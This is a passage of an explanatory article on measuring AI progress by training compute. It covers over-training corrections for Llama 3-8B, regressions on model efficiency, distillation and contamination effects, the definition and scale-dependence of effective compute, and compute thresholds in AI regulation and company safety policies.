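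These models are all from 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI notes that later ones, such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3, did better than older models with the same compute, and that many top performers, such as OpenAI's o1, are missing from the graph because they have no compute estimate. The trend therefore describes models whose compute outsiders can estimate, which may not be typical of the best models.

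### Correcting for over-training

Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. That is nearly a hundred times the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Scaled compute corrects for this extra training by counting only the least compute that would have reached the same loss.

The calculation has three steps. The first is to put N and D into the general formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and add the penalties for limited size (A/N^α) and limited data (B/D^β). With Hoffmann and colleagues' published coefficients, these are 0.175 and 0.084, which total 0.259.

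The next step is to find the compute-optimal model with the same total penalty. A 1% increase in N cuts the size penalty by about α%, and the matching 1% decrease in D raises the data penalty by about β%. These changes cancel at the optimum, so α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty. That divides the 0.259 into 0.117 for size and 0.142 for data.

The last step is to recover N and D from the penalties. This gives a model with 26 billion parameters trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the raw figure of 7.2 × 10^23. The table repeats the calculation with the unrounded coefficients and with the corrected ones from Besiroglu and colleagues.

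| Coefficients | Size penalty | Data penalty | Compute-optimal model with the same loss | Scaled compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 0.175 | 0.084 | 26 billion parameters, 2.3 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.178 | 0.072 | 29 billion parameters, 1.6 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.173 | 0.032 | 34 billion parameters, 0.6 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 |

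The correction divides the model's compute by 2.0 or 5.5, depending on the fit. Nearly all of the difference comes from the data penalty, which shrinks faster as tokens increase under Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients. In that fit, the last several trillion tokens hardly lowered the loss, so the correction removes more of the compute spent on them.

The fits also have to extrapolate far beyond their data. Hoffmann and colleagues' longest runs used 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of Llama 3-8B's total, and a different mixture of text. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, Bi and colleagues found in 2024 that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality data. If so, the right correction also depends on the data.

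Scaled compute can make a comparison worse. Llama 2-70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, close to the compute-optimal ratio for its 70 billion parameters, so under Besiroglu and colleagues' fit its scaled compute is 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP, almost the same as its raw compute of 8.4 × 10^23. The correction therefore places Llama 3-8B at less than a sixth of Llama 2-70B's compute. But on GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI measured 30% for Llama 3-8B and 25% for Llama 2-70B. Both scores are near chance, so this is weak evidence, but they don't suggest that Llama 3-8B belongs so far behind. Over-trained models tend to be recent and to have better training data. Scaled compute corrects for the over-training but not for the data, so it moves these models left on the compute axis even though their scores may not justify the move.

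### A regression on 809 models

One can also leave compute as it is and estimate the other influences alongside it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. The measure of capability was the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, corrected for guessing. The researchers left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because they had no data on the compute used for that. Their equation is:

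log-odds of the score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + residual

The period term measures how much the whole field gained over time, and the developer term measures how much better one company does than others with the same compute. The residual is what remains for a particular model.

Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to a score's log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to 69%, or 90% to 95%. The standard error is 0.19, so the true effect could plausibly raise a score of 50% to anywhere between 60% and 76%.

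Dividing any other term by 0.789, the log-odds gained per tenfold increase in compute, converts it to orders of magnitude of compute. Microsoft's developer term is 1.407, so its models did as well as small developers' models trained with 10^(1.407/0.789), or about 60 times, as much compute. DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold. After allowing for developer and period, the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten main developers' models still differed 41-fold in compute efficiency. That gap is equivalent to about 1.3 log-odds, or the difference between 50% and 78%.

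Mertens and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation between models each influence accounts for. They added the influences in every possible order and averaged how much each one improved the fit. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation, developer and period together accounted for about a fifth, and 47% was unexplained. Among the main developers' models alone, compute accounted for 45%.

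Compute may matter more than its low share suggests. 770 of the leaderboard models were built on only 211 base models, and Mertens and colleagues gave each one the token count of its base model. Two fine-tuned versions of the same base model therefore have the same compute estimate but may score very differently, and compute can't explain any of that difference. The residual also includes errors in the compute estimates, so the 41-fold gap probably overstates how much efficiency varies.

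### What the frontier share is a share of

Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute. They calculated this share for a single model at a time, dividing the compute term in the equation by the sum of all the model's terms. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2-70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. These figures are compatible with the 32% because they break down one model's score, while the 32% applies to differences among hundreds of models.

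Calculating compute's share requires a starting point, because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. The starting point that gives the reported figures can be calculated from the published coefficients. For Llama 2-70B, the developer and residual terms add up to about 1.4 log-odds. For GPT-4.5, the period, developer and residual terms add up to about 1.0. The table shows compute's share for three starting points.

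| Compute counted from | Llama 2-70B | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 77% | 88% |
| 10^20 FLOP | 69% | 85% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 52% | 81% |

The reported shares match a starting point of about 10^18 FLOP, roughly a millionth of Llama 2-70B's compute. With a starting point of 10^22 FLOP, compute would account for only half of the frontier model's performance in 2023. Neither starting point is wrong, so the percentage doesn't mean much by itself.

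Comparing two models is a better test because the change between them doesn't depend on a starting point. Between Llama 2-70B and GPT-4.5, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. In the equation, compute contributes +2.9, which is more than the whole gain. General progress adds 0.7, the developer adds 0.3, and the residual subtracts 1.3.

But that result depends on GPT-4.5's training compute, which Mertens and colleagues put at 10^27.6 FLOP, about 5,000 times Llama 2-70B's. They took the estimate from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates the size of unpublished models, and they say such figures are very uncertain. If the estimate is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1, and the unexpectedly low residual shrinks from −1.3 to −0.5. We would expect a large negative residual if the compute estimate were too high.

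The slope may also be too steep for large models. When Mertens and colleagues fitted only the larger half of the main developers' models, the slope fell to 0.47, which would make compute's contribution 1.7. But noisy compute estimates can flatten a fitted slope, so 0.47 may be too low.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, which made DeepSeek V3 the best model, with 10^25.8 FLOP. Compute still contributed most, at +1.5 log-odds. However, DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and each token passes through only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP with total parameters and 3.3 × 10^24 with active ones. Mertens and colleagues' figure matches the calculation with total parameters, so they seem to have overstated the compute about 18-fold. With the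 smaller figure and the same slope, compute contributes about 0.5 log-odds of an actual gain of 1.8. Overstating the compute would also make DeepSeek look less efficient than it is, which may be why its estimated advantage over small developers was only 2.3-fold.

Still, compute was probably the largest cause of progress at the frontier in those years, since it grew so much more than anything else. The evidence that it accounted for as much as 80 to 90% of that progress is weak.

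### Families with different slopes

Mertens and colleagues' equation gives every developer the same slope, so a more efficient developer is ahead by the same factor at every scale. Ruan and colleagues let the slope vary and found large differences.

The capability scores come from a principal component analysis of models' scores on eight benchmarks. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, and each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first component puts a positive weight on every benchmark, so it works as a measure of general ability. The next two mainly reflect reasoning and programming, and the three together account for about 97% of the variation.

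Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the slope varied widely, from 0.13 per tenfold increase for Meta's older OPT models to 0.52 for Llama 2 and 0.58 for Code Llama. Ruan and colleagues' explanation is that all families share the same few underlying abilities and differ only in efficiency.

To put the families on one axis, they ask how much compute a reference family would have needed to match a given model. With Llama 2 as the reference and x as the logarithm of compute in units of 10^21 FLOP, two of their fitted lines are:

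Llama 2: ability = 0.52x − 0.92
Falcon: ability = 0.29x − 0.44

A Falcon model trained with 10^23 FLOP has an ability of 0.14. Llama 2 reaches 0.14 with 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so the two families are about equally efficient at that scale. At 10^24 FLOP, Falcon's ability is 0.43, which Llama 2 reaches with only 4 × 10^23, so Falcon is less than half as efficient there. Because the ratio changes with scale, no single factor converts one family's compute into the other's. This simplified version uses only the first component, while Ruan and colleagues weight the components differently for each task they want to predict.

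Some of the difference in slopes may come from the benchmarks. Weak models score near chance on many of them. In that range a real improvement hardly changes the score, which would make a weak family's line look flat.

This axis is useful for prediction. Ruan and colleagues used scores on ordinary benchmarks to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. But they calculate "Llama 2-equivalent compute" from benchmark scores, so a forecaster can't use it for a model that hasn't been trained yet.

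### The best scores at a given compute

If scores at each level of compute are too scattered for the average to be useful, a forecaster could look at the top of the range instead. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute exceed. They fitted an S-shaped curve for each of six benchmarks, using about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones, most of them from fine-tuned models. They did not use the highest score because a few outliers could determine it.

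At 10^24 FLOP, this boundary is 56% on MMLU-Pro, 42% on GPQA and 54% on MATH Level 5. Qwen1.5-72B, trained with slightly more compute, scored 19% on MATH Level 5 in Epoch AI's tests. The testing conditions differed, so this comparison shows only roughly how far a well-known model can fall below what was possible.

The boundary is only useful for forecasting if it doesn't move over time. Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, fitted the curve to each of the first three, and checked what share of the next period's models fell below it. If the boundary hadn't moved, the share would be 98%. On four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the share was within 2 percentage points of that in every period. On MATH Level 5, newer models exceeded the boundary more often than expected. They also tested about 2,400 models that weren't on the leaderboard, some released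 as late as March 2026. The old boundaries mostly held for these models, and MATH Level 5 was again the main exception.

This is less stable than it sounds. Only 2% of models should exceed the boundary, so a deviation of 2 points could mean that none do or that twice as many do. The periods in the main test were also short, mostly three months. By this measure, accounting for compute helps only moderately: the S-shaped curve missed the target share by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

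The results are very different when capability is plotted against parameters instead of compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the boundary rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro and from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the start and end of the data. Later models of that size probably trained on far more tokens, so part of this rise comes from extra compute. That could explain why the MMLU-Pro boundary moved so much for a given size but so little for a given amount of compute. The MATH Level 5 boundary moved on both measures. Better post-training is a likely reason, since base models score far below the boundary on MATH Level 5 but close to it on MMLU-Pro.

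### Inputs that training compute leaves out

Some of the scatter comes from things that helped a model but aren't counted in its compute figure, such as distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Epoch AI says that Flash's training therefore implicitly includes Pro's compute. The September 2024 version of Flash scored 58% on MATH Level 5, while the first version of Pro, from February, scored 36%.

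Distillation can make progress in efficiency look much larger than it was. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute that the main developers needed to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell about 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-4 15B, and training what was left to imitate the original. Nemotron-4 15B had itself trained on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. If that compute is included, Minitron needed more than Flan-UL2. The lower figure is right for a company that already has the large model, but a newcomer needs enough compute to train both models, unless it can use somebody else's large one.

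Synthetic data (training text written by another model) raises the same problem. Ruan and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi models as trained on such data, and this may partly explain Microsoft's 60-fold advantage. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, add that developers also spend compute on experiments and on models they never release. The final run benefits from all this work, but a count of its operations includes none of it.

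Contamination, where test questions get into the training data, raises scores with almost no extra compute. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in AIME 2025, a math competition held in February 2025. If models released afterward had memorized the problems, they would do better on AIME than expected from their scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better than expected, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). This method would not detect contamination in models that had memorized both sets.

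A developer can also prepare a model for a type of test without showing it the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and stress that it isn't cheating. The term covers any use of knowledge about the tests during training, such as adding many multiple-choice questions to the data because benchmarks use them.

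*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which researchers chose pretraining text to match a set of ten benchmarks. At between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP, the resulting models needed 55% as much compute as models trained on a well-filtered standard dataset to reach the same average score, and 21% as much as models trained on unfiltered text. On another collection of text, the advantage over existing filters was as large as 2.8-fold. When the researchers matched the data to a single benchmark, scores on the others often fell. Someone who saw only the matched benchmark would think the developer had found a more efficient way to train.

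Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjust for such differences by fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it, so that all have had practice. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where they work, reports that before the adjustment, newer models seemed to make better use of their compute on MMLU than older ones. Afterward, old and new models followed the same scaling law, and scores began to rise at a much smaller scale. If other benchmarks behave like this, raw compute is a better common axis than the scatter suggests, and part of newer models' apparent efficiency comes from practice for the test. However, the adjustment requires fine-tuning each model, so outsiders can't easily apply it to closed models, which include many of the most capable ones.

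## What is effective compute, and can it be measured?

Effective compute is raw training compute multiplied by a factor for better methods:

effective compute = A × C

Here A, also called the compute-equivalent gain, is the method's compute advantage over a stated baseline. If a new method matches the baseline's performance with a fifth of the compute, A is 5, and a run of 10^25 FLOP with that method counts as 5 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

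The multiplier A is meant to account for newer models tending to outperform older ones trained with the same compute. If it works, two models with equal effective compute should be about equally capable whatever their age, and a forecaster can combine growth in compute and better algorithms in one number. Raw compute has grown by about 4.2 times a year. If A grows by 3 times a year, effective compute grows by about 12.6 times a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude.

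### How to calculate the multiplier

To find A, a researcher picks a performance level that the new method has reached, then divides the compute the old method would have needed to reach it by the compute the new method used. Researchers usually estimate the old method's compute by extending its scaling curve, because a huge training run with outdated methods is rarely worth the money.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The scaling curve for the 2025 methods implies that matching the new model with them would take 10^26 FLOP. Effective compute therefore rose tenfold. The larger run accounts for a factor of 3, and better methods account for the remaining factor, A, which is 10^26 / (3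 × 10^25), or about 3.3.

The company could also train a model with the 2026 methods but only the 2025 amount of compute, 10^25 FLOP. In Davidson's example, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this model, so A is now 2.5. Both calculations are correct, but they give different values because the new methods help more in larger runs and each calculation measures them at a different run size.

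The better answer depends on the purpose. Davidson wants to know whether progress could accelerate if AI systems took over the research on algorithms while the supply of compute stayed almost fixed. He needs the 2.5 for that, because the larger run that produced the 3.3 wouldn't be available. He guesses that companies use the first calculation but repeat it every few months, so compute grows little between measurements and the overestimate is small. Outsiders can't check this, and he asks companies to publish the relevant data.

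### Estimates of how fast methods improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the growth of A from loss. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They adapted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula so that a model's parameters and tokens count for more the later it was published. Effective parameters are N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year and g is a fitted growth rate. Effective tokens are defined the same way, with their own growth rate. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of A.

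In their preferred version, A doubled every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). That is a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3), usually rounded to 3. If that trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000. Raw compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it still contributed more.

The researchers warn that no comparison in their data shows a gain close to 22,000-fold. They also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. Versions of the formula with changing exponents predicted held-out results about as well as the preferred version, so the data don't show whether the gains depend on scale.

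Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability score per model, by the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Then they assumed that

capability = k·ln C + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models within a single Llama family, where the training recipe stayed the same. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The average k was 0.168, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

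The answer depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

A lower k means that compute helps less, so better methods must explain more of the progress. The researchers don't know why Llama 3.1's k is so low, and each family has only four models. The central estimate of 6 therefore has a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. When they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate was 9.

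A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, got much higher rates from models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several capability levels, the researcher measured how quickly the least compute needed to reach that level fell as new models came out. The median rate was 16 times a year and a weighted average was about 60, but the rates at individual levels ranged from about 2 to about 30,000. The researcher's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

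Catching up should be faster than progress at the frontier. A later developer can train on the outputs of an earlier model, as Nvidia did with Minitron, without counting the earlier model's compute. Later models are also more likely to use extra inference compute, which these records leave out. The catch-up rate is useful for predicting how soon a smaller company could copy today's best model, but it would exaggerate how much the best models improve when compute stays the same.

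The gaps between these estimates grow quickly as the rates compound. After three years, an annual rate of 3 gives a multiplier of 27, a rate of 6 gives 216, and the catch-up rates give between about 4,000 and 216,000. A forecaster who takes the rate of algorithmic progress from the wrong study can easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

### Larsen's objections

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, argues that people who use effective compute rarely state enough for the number to be meaningful. They have to specify a benchmark, a scale and a baseline method, because the algorithmic efficiency multiplier, A, can change with each of them.

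Loss is the usual benchmark, but many improvements barely affect it. Prompting a model to reason in steps, or giving it software for using tools, doesn't make it better at predicting ordinary text. Measured by loss, A would be 1 for such a technique, even if it greatly improved the model's results on math problems. Ho and colleagues deliberately left these post-training gains out of their 2024 estimate, so their figure of 3 times a year should be too low as a measure of progress in what models can do.

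Test scores include those gains, but models' relative strengths vary from test to test. In the 2025 study, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a software engineering benchmark than its overall capability score predicted. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Calculating A from programming scores would therefore favor Anthropic's methods, and calculating it from image scores would favor Google's. Averaging over 38 benchmarks hides these differences, and a different set of benchmarks would give a different average.

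Larsen's objection about scale is the most serious, because it would remain even if everyone agreed on a benchmark.

### When the curves are not parallel

Suppose a researcher plots loss (minus the irreducible part) against compute on logarithmic axes for an old and a new method, and each gives a straight line. The horizontal distance between the lines is the logarithm of A, the factor by which the old method needs more compute to reach the same loss. One value of A describes the whole improvement if the lines are parallel, but if their slopes differ, A depends on where along the lines it is measured.

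Davidson imagines a mixture-of-experts design that multiplies effective compute by 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A developer who uses this design and scales up from the smaller run to the larger one uses 100,000 times as much raw compute, but about 360,000 times as much effective compute. The extra factor of 3.6 looks like algorithmic progress in the records, although nobody invented a new algorithm between the two runs.

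Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how far real methods behave like this. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. They trained small models of both kinds on the same web text, tuned the learning rate for each, and subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9. The fitted lines were:

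LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067
Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

The transformer's line is steeper, so its advantage grows with compute. Setting the two losses equal gives the multiplier at any scale. The table's values are approximate because they use the rounded constants above, and the last two rows extrapolate well beyond the experiments.

| LSTM compute (FLOP) | Transformer compute for the same loss (FLOP) | A |
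|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 26 |
| 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 94 |
| 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^19 | 340 |

Even "A at 10^22 FLOP" is ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which model uses 10^22 FLOP. In the last row, it is the LSTM. If it is the transformer instead, then by the same equations an LSTM would need about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, and A is about 3,200. Any estimate of effective compute therefore has to specify which model's compute it starts from, since this choice can change the result tenfold.

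The older method may also stop improving. Larsen points out that if LSTM scores levelled off on some benchmark, a slightly better transformer could appear equivalent to a million-fold increase in compute. If no amount of compute could bring the LSTM up to the transformer's score, A would be infinite.

A method's compute multiplier can also grow with scale without a steeper slope. Gundlach and colleagues calculated what developers gained by switching from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size to Hoffmann and colleagues', assuming that the latter's formula is correct. Gundlach and colleagues' equation gives a multiplier of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, and 7 at 10^23, because the two recommendations nearly agree for small models and differ more for larger ones.

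In the researchers' tests, most other improvements seem to be modest and about equally useful at every scale. Removing the main changes made to the transformer since 2017 changed the slope only from −0.093 to −0.089. The improvements also overlap. At small scale, multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from LSTM to transformer, predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

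For a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352, new advice on model size a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of about 2.6. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on the amount of compute, made up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20 times, which is less than the improvement in computer hardware over a decade. If this is right, companies with the largest budgets received most of the benefit of better algorithms.

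The total is very uncertain. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and the results are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude to reach 2023 budgets. Changing the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so better tuning might shrink the gap. The experiments are good evidence that A grows with scale for this change of design, but much weaker evidence for its value in 2023.

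*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organization Forethought, suggests that scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues claim. They counted mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one paper that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a twentyfold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both papers, the gain rises with compute. Some other methods may lose value with scale. Forethought mentions a paper in which filtering the training text helped small runs but eventually harmed large ones.

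Checking such claims directly takes a lot of compute, which limits what outsiders can test. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a study that included multi-headed attention, a standard part of the transformer, but left out a full mixture-of-experts design because the researchers didn't have the compute for it.

### Growth that depends on the baseline

When a method's advantage depends on scale, even the growth rate of A depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. A grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage widens as the runs get larger, but stays at 2 relative to an ordinary transformer.

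The models are the same in both cases. A developer whose methods haven't changed for years could truthfully report rapid algorithmic progress by comparing its models with an LSTM. (The zero depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts gives a constant gain. On Forethought's figures, the growth relative to an ordinary transformer would be above zero but still different from 63%.)

This affects the 2024 estimate of a threefold improvement per year. Ho and colleagues treated the improvement as a function of the date, but compute budgets rose steadily over the same years. If much of the gain came from larger runs that made better use of the transformer, the improvement would slow when budgets stopped growing. A forecaster who multiplies a trend in A by a trend in C assumes the two are independent, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest they aren't.

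### Does effective compute predict anything?

There is a danger of circular reasoning when A comes from capability scores. In the 2025 study's equation, capability = k·ln C + b, a baseline method has some quality b₀. A method of quality b then has a multiplier of e^((b − b₀)/k). Taking the logarithm of effective compute gives

ln(A × C) = ln C + (b − b₀)/k = (capability − b₀)/k

Raw compute no longer appears on the right-hand side of the equation. Effective compute is just the capability score in different units, so plotting one against the other gives a perfect straight line whatever the data.

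GPT-4 and GPT-5 had capability scores of 1.60 and 2.65 in the study. With k at 0.168, GPT-5 has about 520 times GPT-4's effective compute. This calculation doesn't use GPT-5's training compute, so the result would be the same even if OpenAI had used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4. With Llama 2's k the ratio would be about 190, and with Llama 3.1's it would be about 6,300.

The best reply is that a forecaster can measure A on one set of tasks and use it on another. Suppose a developer finds in small runs that a new method reaches a given loss with a third of the compute, and that the gain holds as the runs get larger. The developer can then multiply the planned compute budget for the next model by three and read a predicted test score off the old method's curve of scores against compute. Because that prediction could turn out to be wrong, effective compute has empirical content when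 used in this way.

How accurate the prediction is depends on how general the improvement is. Some evidence suggests that progress on different tests is correlated. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their capability scores and the logarithm of time horizons for about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest and found a high correlation (R² = 0.85). But this supports the capability score as a predictor, and a forecaster who already has that score gains nothing by converting it into effective compute. The conversion helps only for a model that doesn't exist yet, and A must then be estimated from experiments like the developer's small runs or from a past trend.

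The reply is also weaker for some improvements than for others. A better optimizer probably helps with most tasks, but training text chosen to match one benchmark can lower scores on others. An A measured on that benchmark would then predict scores on the others poorly.

### What a tenfold increase might buy

Effective compute also needs to be translated into something people care about. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposes a translation for AI systems that already match the best human professionals. It suggests that ten times the effective compute could run three times as many copies of the system, each more skilled and 1.25 times faster.

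The essay describes the gain in skill in two ways. In the first, a system's rank among human professionals improves 20-fold, so a system that matched the 1,000th best software engineer would match the 50th best. In the second, which the author prefers, skill rises by about 1.2 standard deviations, assuming that ability in a profession follows a bell curve.

These versions agree only in part of the range. In a profession of two million people, someone three standard deviations above the median ranks about 2,700th. A rise of 1.2 standard deviations would take that person to about 27th, a 100-fold improvement. For someone one standard deviation above the median, the same rise improves rank only about 11-fold. Rank also becomes hard to interpret for a system that is already better than everyone.

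The evidence for the 1.2 figure is thin. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about half a standard deviation on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and by 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE, an exam for graduate schools. The author guesses that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times more effective compute. Comparisons with brain size and with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, suggest larger gains of 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase. The author calls the essay speculative and the error bars huge. GPT-4's effective compute is itself a guess, so errors in A also affect the exchange rate.

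### Compute as a trigger for rules

Governments and companies have used both raw and effective compute to decide which models to examine more closely. The European Union's AI Act uses raw compute, and presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Larsen notes that the US executive order on AI (issued in 2023 and since revoked) also used raw compute, while the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind referred to effective compute.

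Raw compute is the easier of the two to apply, because developers know it roughly in advance and auditors can check it against chip records. But it can rank models in the wrong order. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and DeepSeek-V2.5 is far below it, yet DeepSeek-V2.5 did much better on MATH Level 5. A fixed threshold also corresponds to greater capability as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by 3 times a year, then after three years a model trained with 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP can match one that originally needed 10^25. If it falls by 6 times a year, 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP is enough.

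Effective compute should correct for this, but a rule that uses it has to specify all the choices Larsen lists, and the policies he quotes didn't. OpenAI promised to run its safety evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, but didn't define the term. Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute a model would have taken without improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning, and tracked it by measures such as loss. That definition didn't specify which older techniques formed the baseline, at what scale to compare them, or how to treat improvements that don't show up in loss. Both wordings come from past policies, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the criticism may not apply to the current rules.

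The missing details could change how often a company tests its models. If raw compute stays constant and only the methods improve, effective compute doubles every six months with the multiplier from the Llama 2 family (a factor of 4 a year), but in less than three months with the one from Llama 3.1 (a factor of 20 a year). A company could use either multiplier and say that it was following its policy.

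Larsen would rather use test scores directly. A company could run a cheap benchmark often and carry out its thorough safety evaluations whenever the score had risen by, say, 5%. He admits that a developer could cheat by making a model do badly on the cheap benchmark, but a developer could manipulate effective compute the same way, because A also comes from a benchmark.

Methods that work best at large scale strengthen one argument for limiting raw training compute. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and also restrict research on algorithms, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. If most of that fall came from methods that work best in very large runs, progress under the cap would be slower, and there would be less need to restrict research. Letting training runs grow while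 trying to restrict algorithms would be harder, since larger runs make good new methods easier to notice.

Forethought's argument concerns pretraining loss, where the evidence is best, and nobody has measured a comparable curve for the later stages of training. A cap would also do little about distillation from existing models. Raw compute still seems the better choice for deciding which developers must report a training run, because both sides can calculate it in advance and get nearly the same answer, but deciding how dangerous the finished model is requires testing it.

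## How should reinforcement learning and inference compute be counted?

Until September 2024, training compute was mostly pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says most language models took about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for all later training. That month, OpenAI introduced o1, the first "reasoning model", trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before answering. o1 did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on hard science and math questions. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, the extra training probably added less than 20% to the training compute, so the two models would be at almost the same point on a logarithmic compute axis. o1 also used much more compute for each answer, which training compute doesn't include.

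### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

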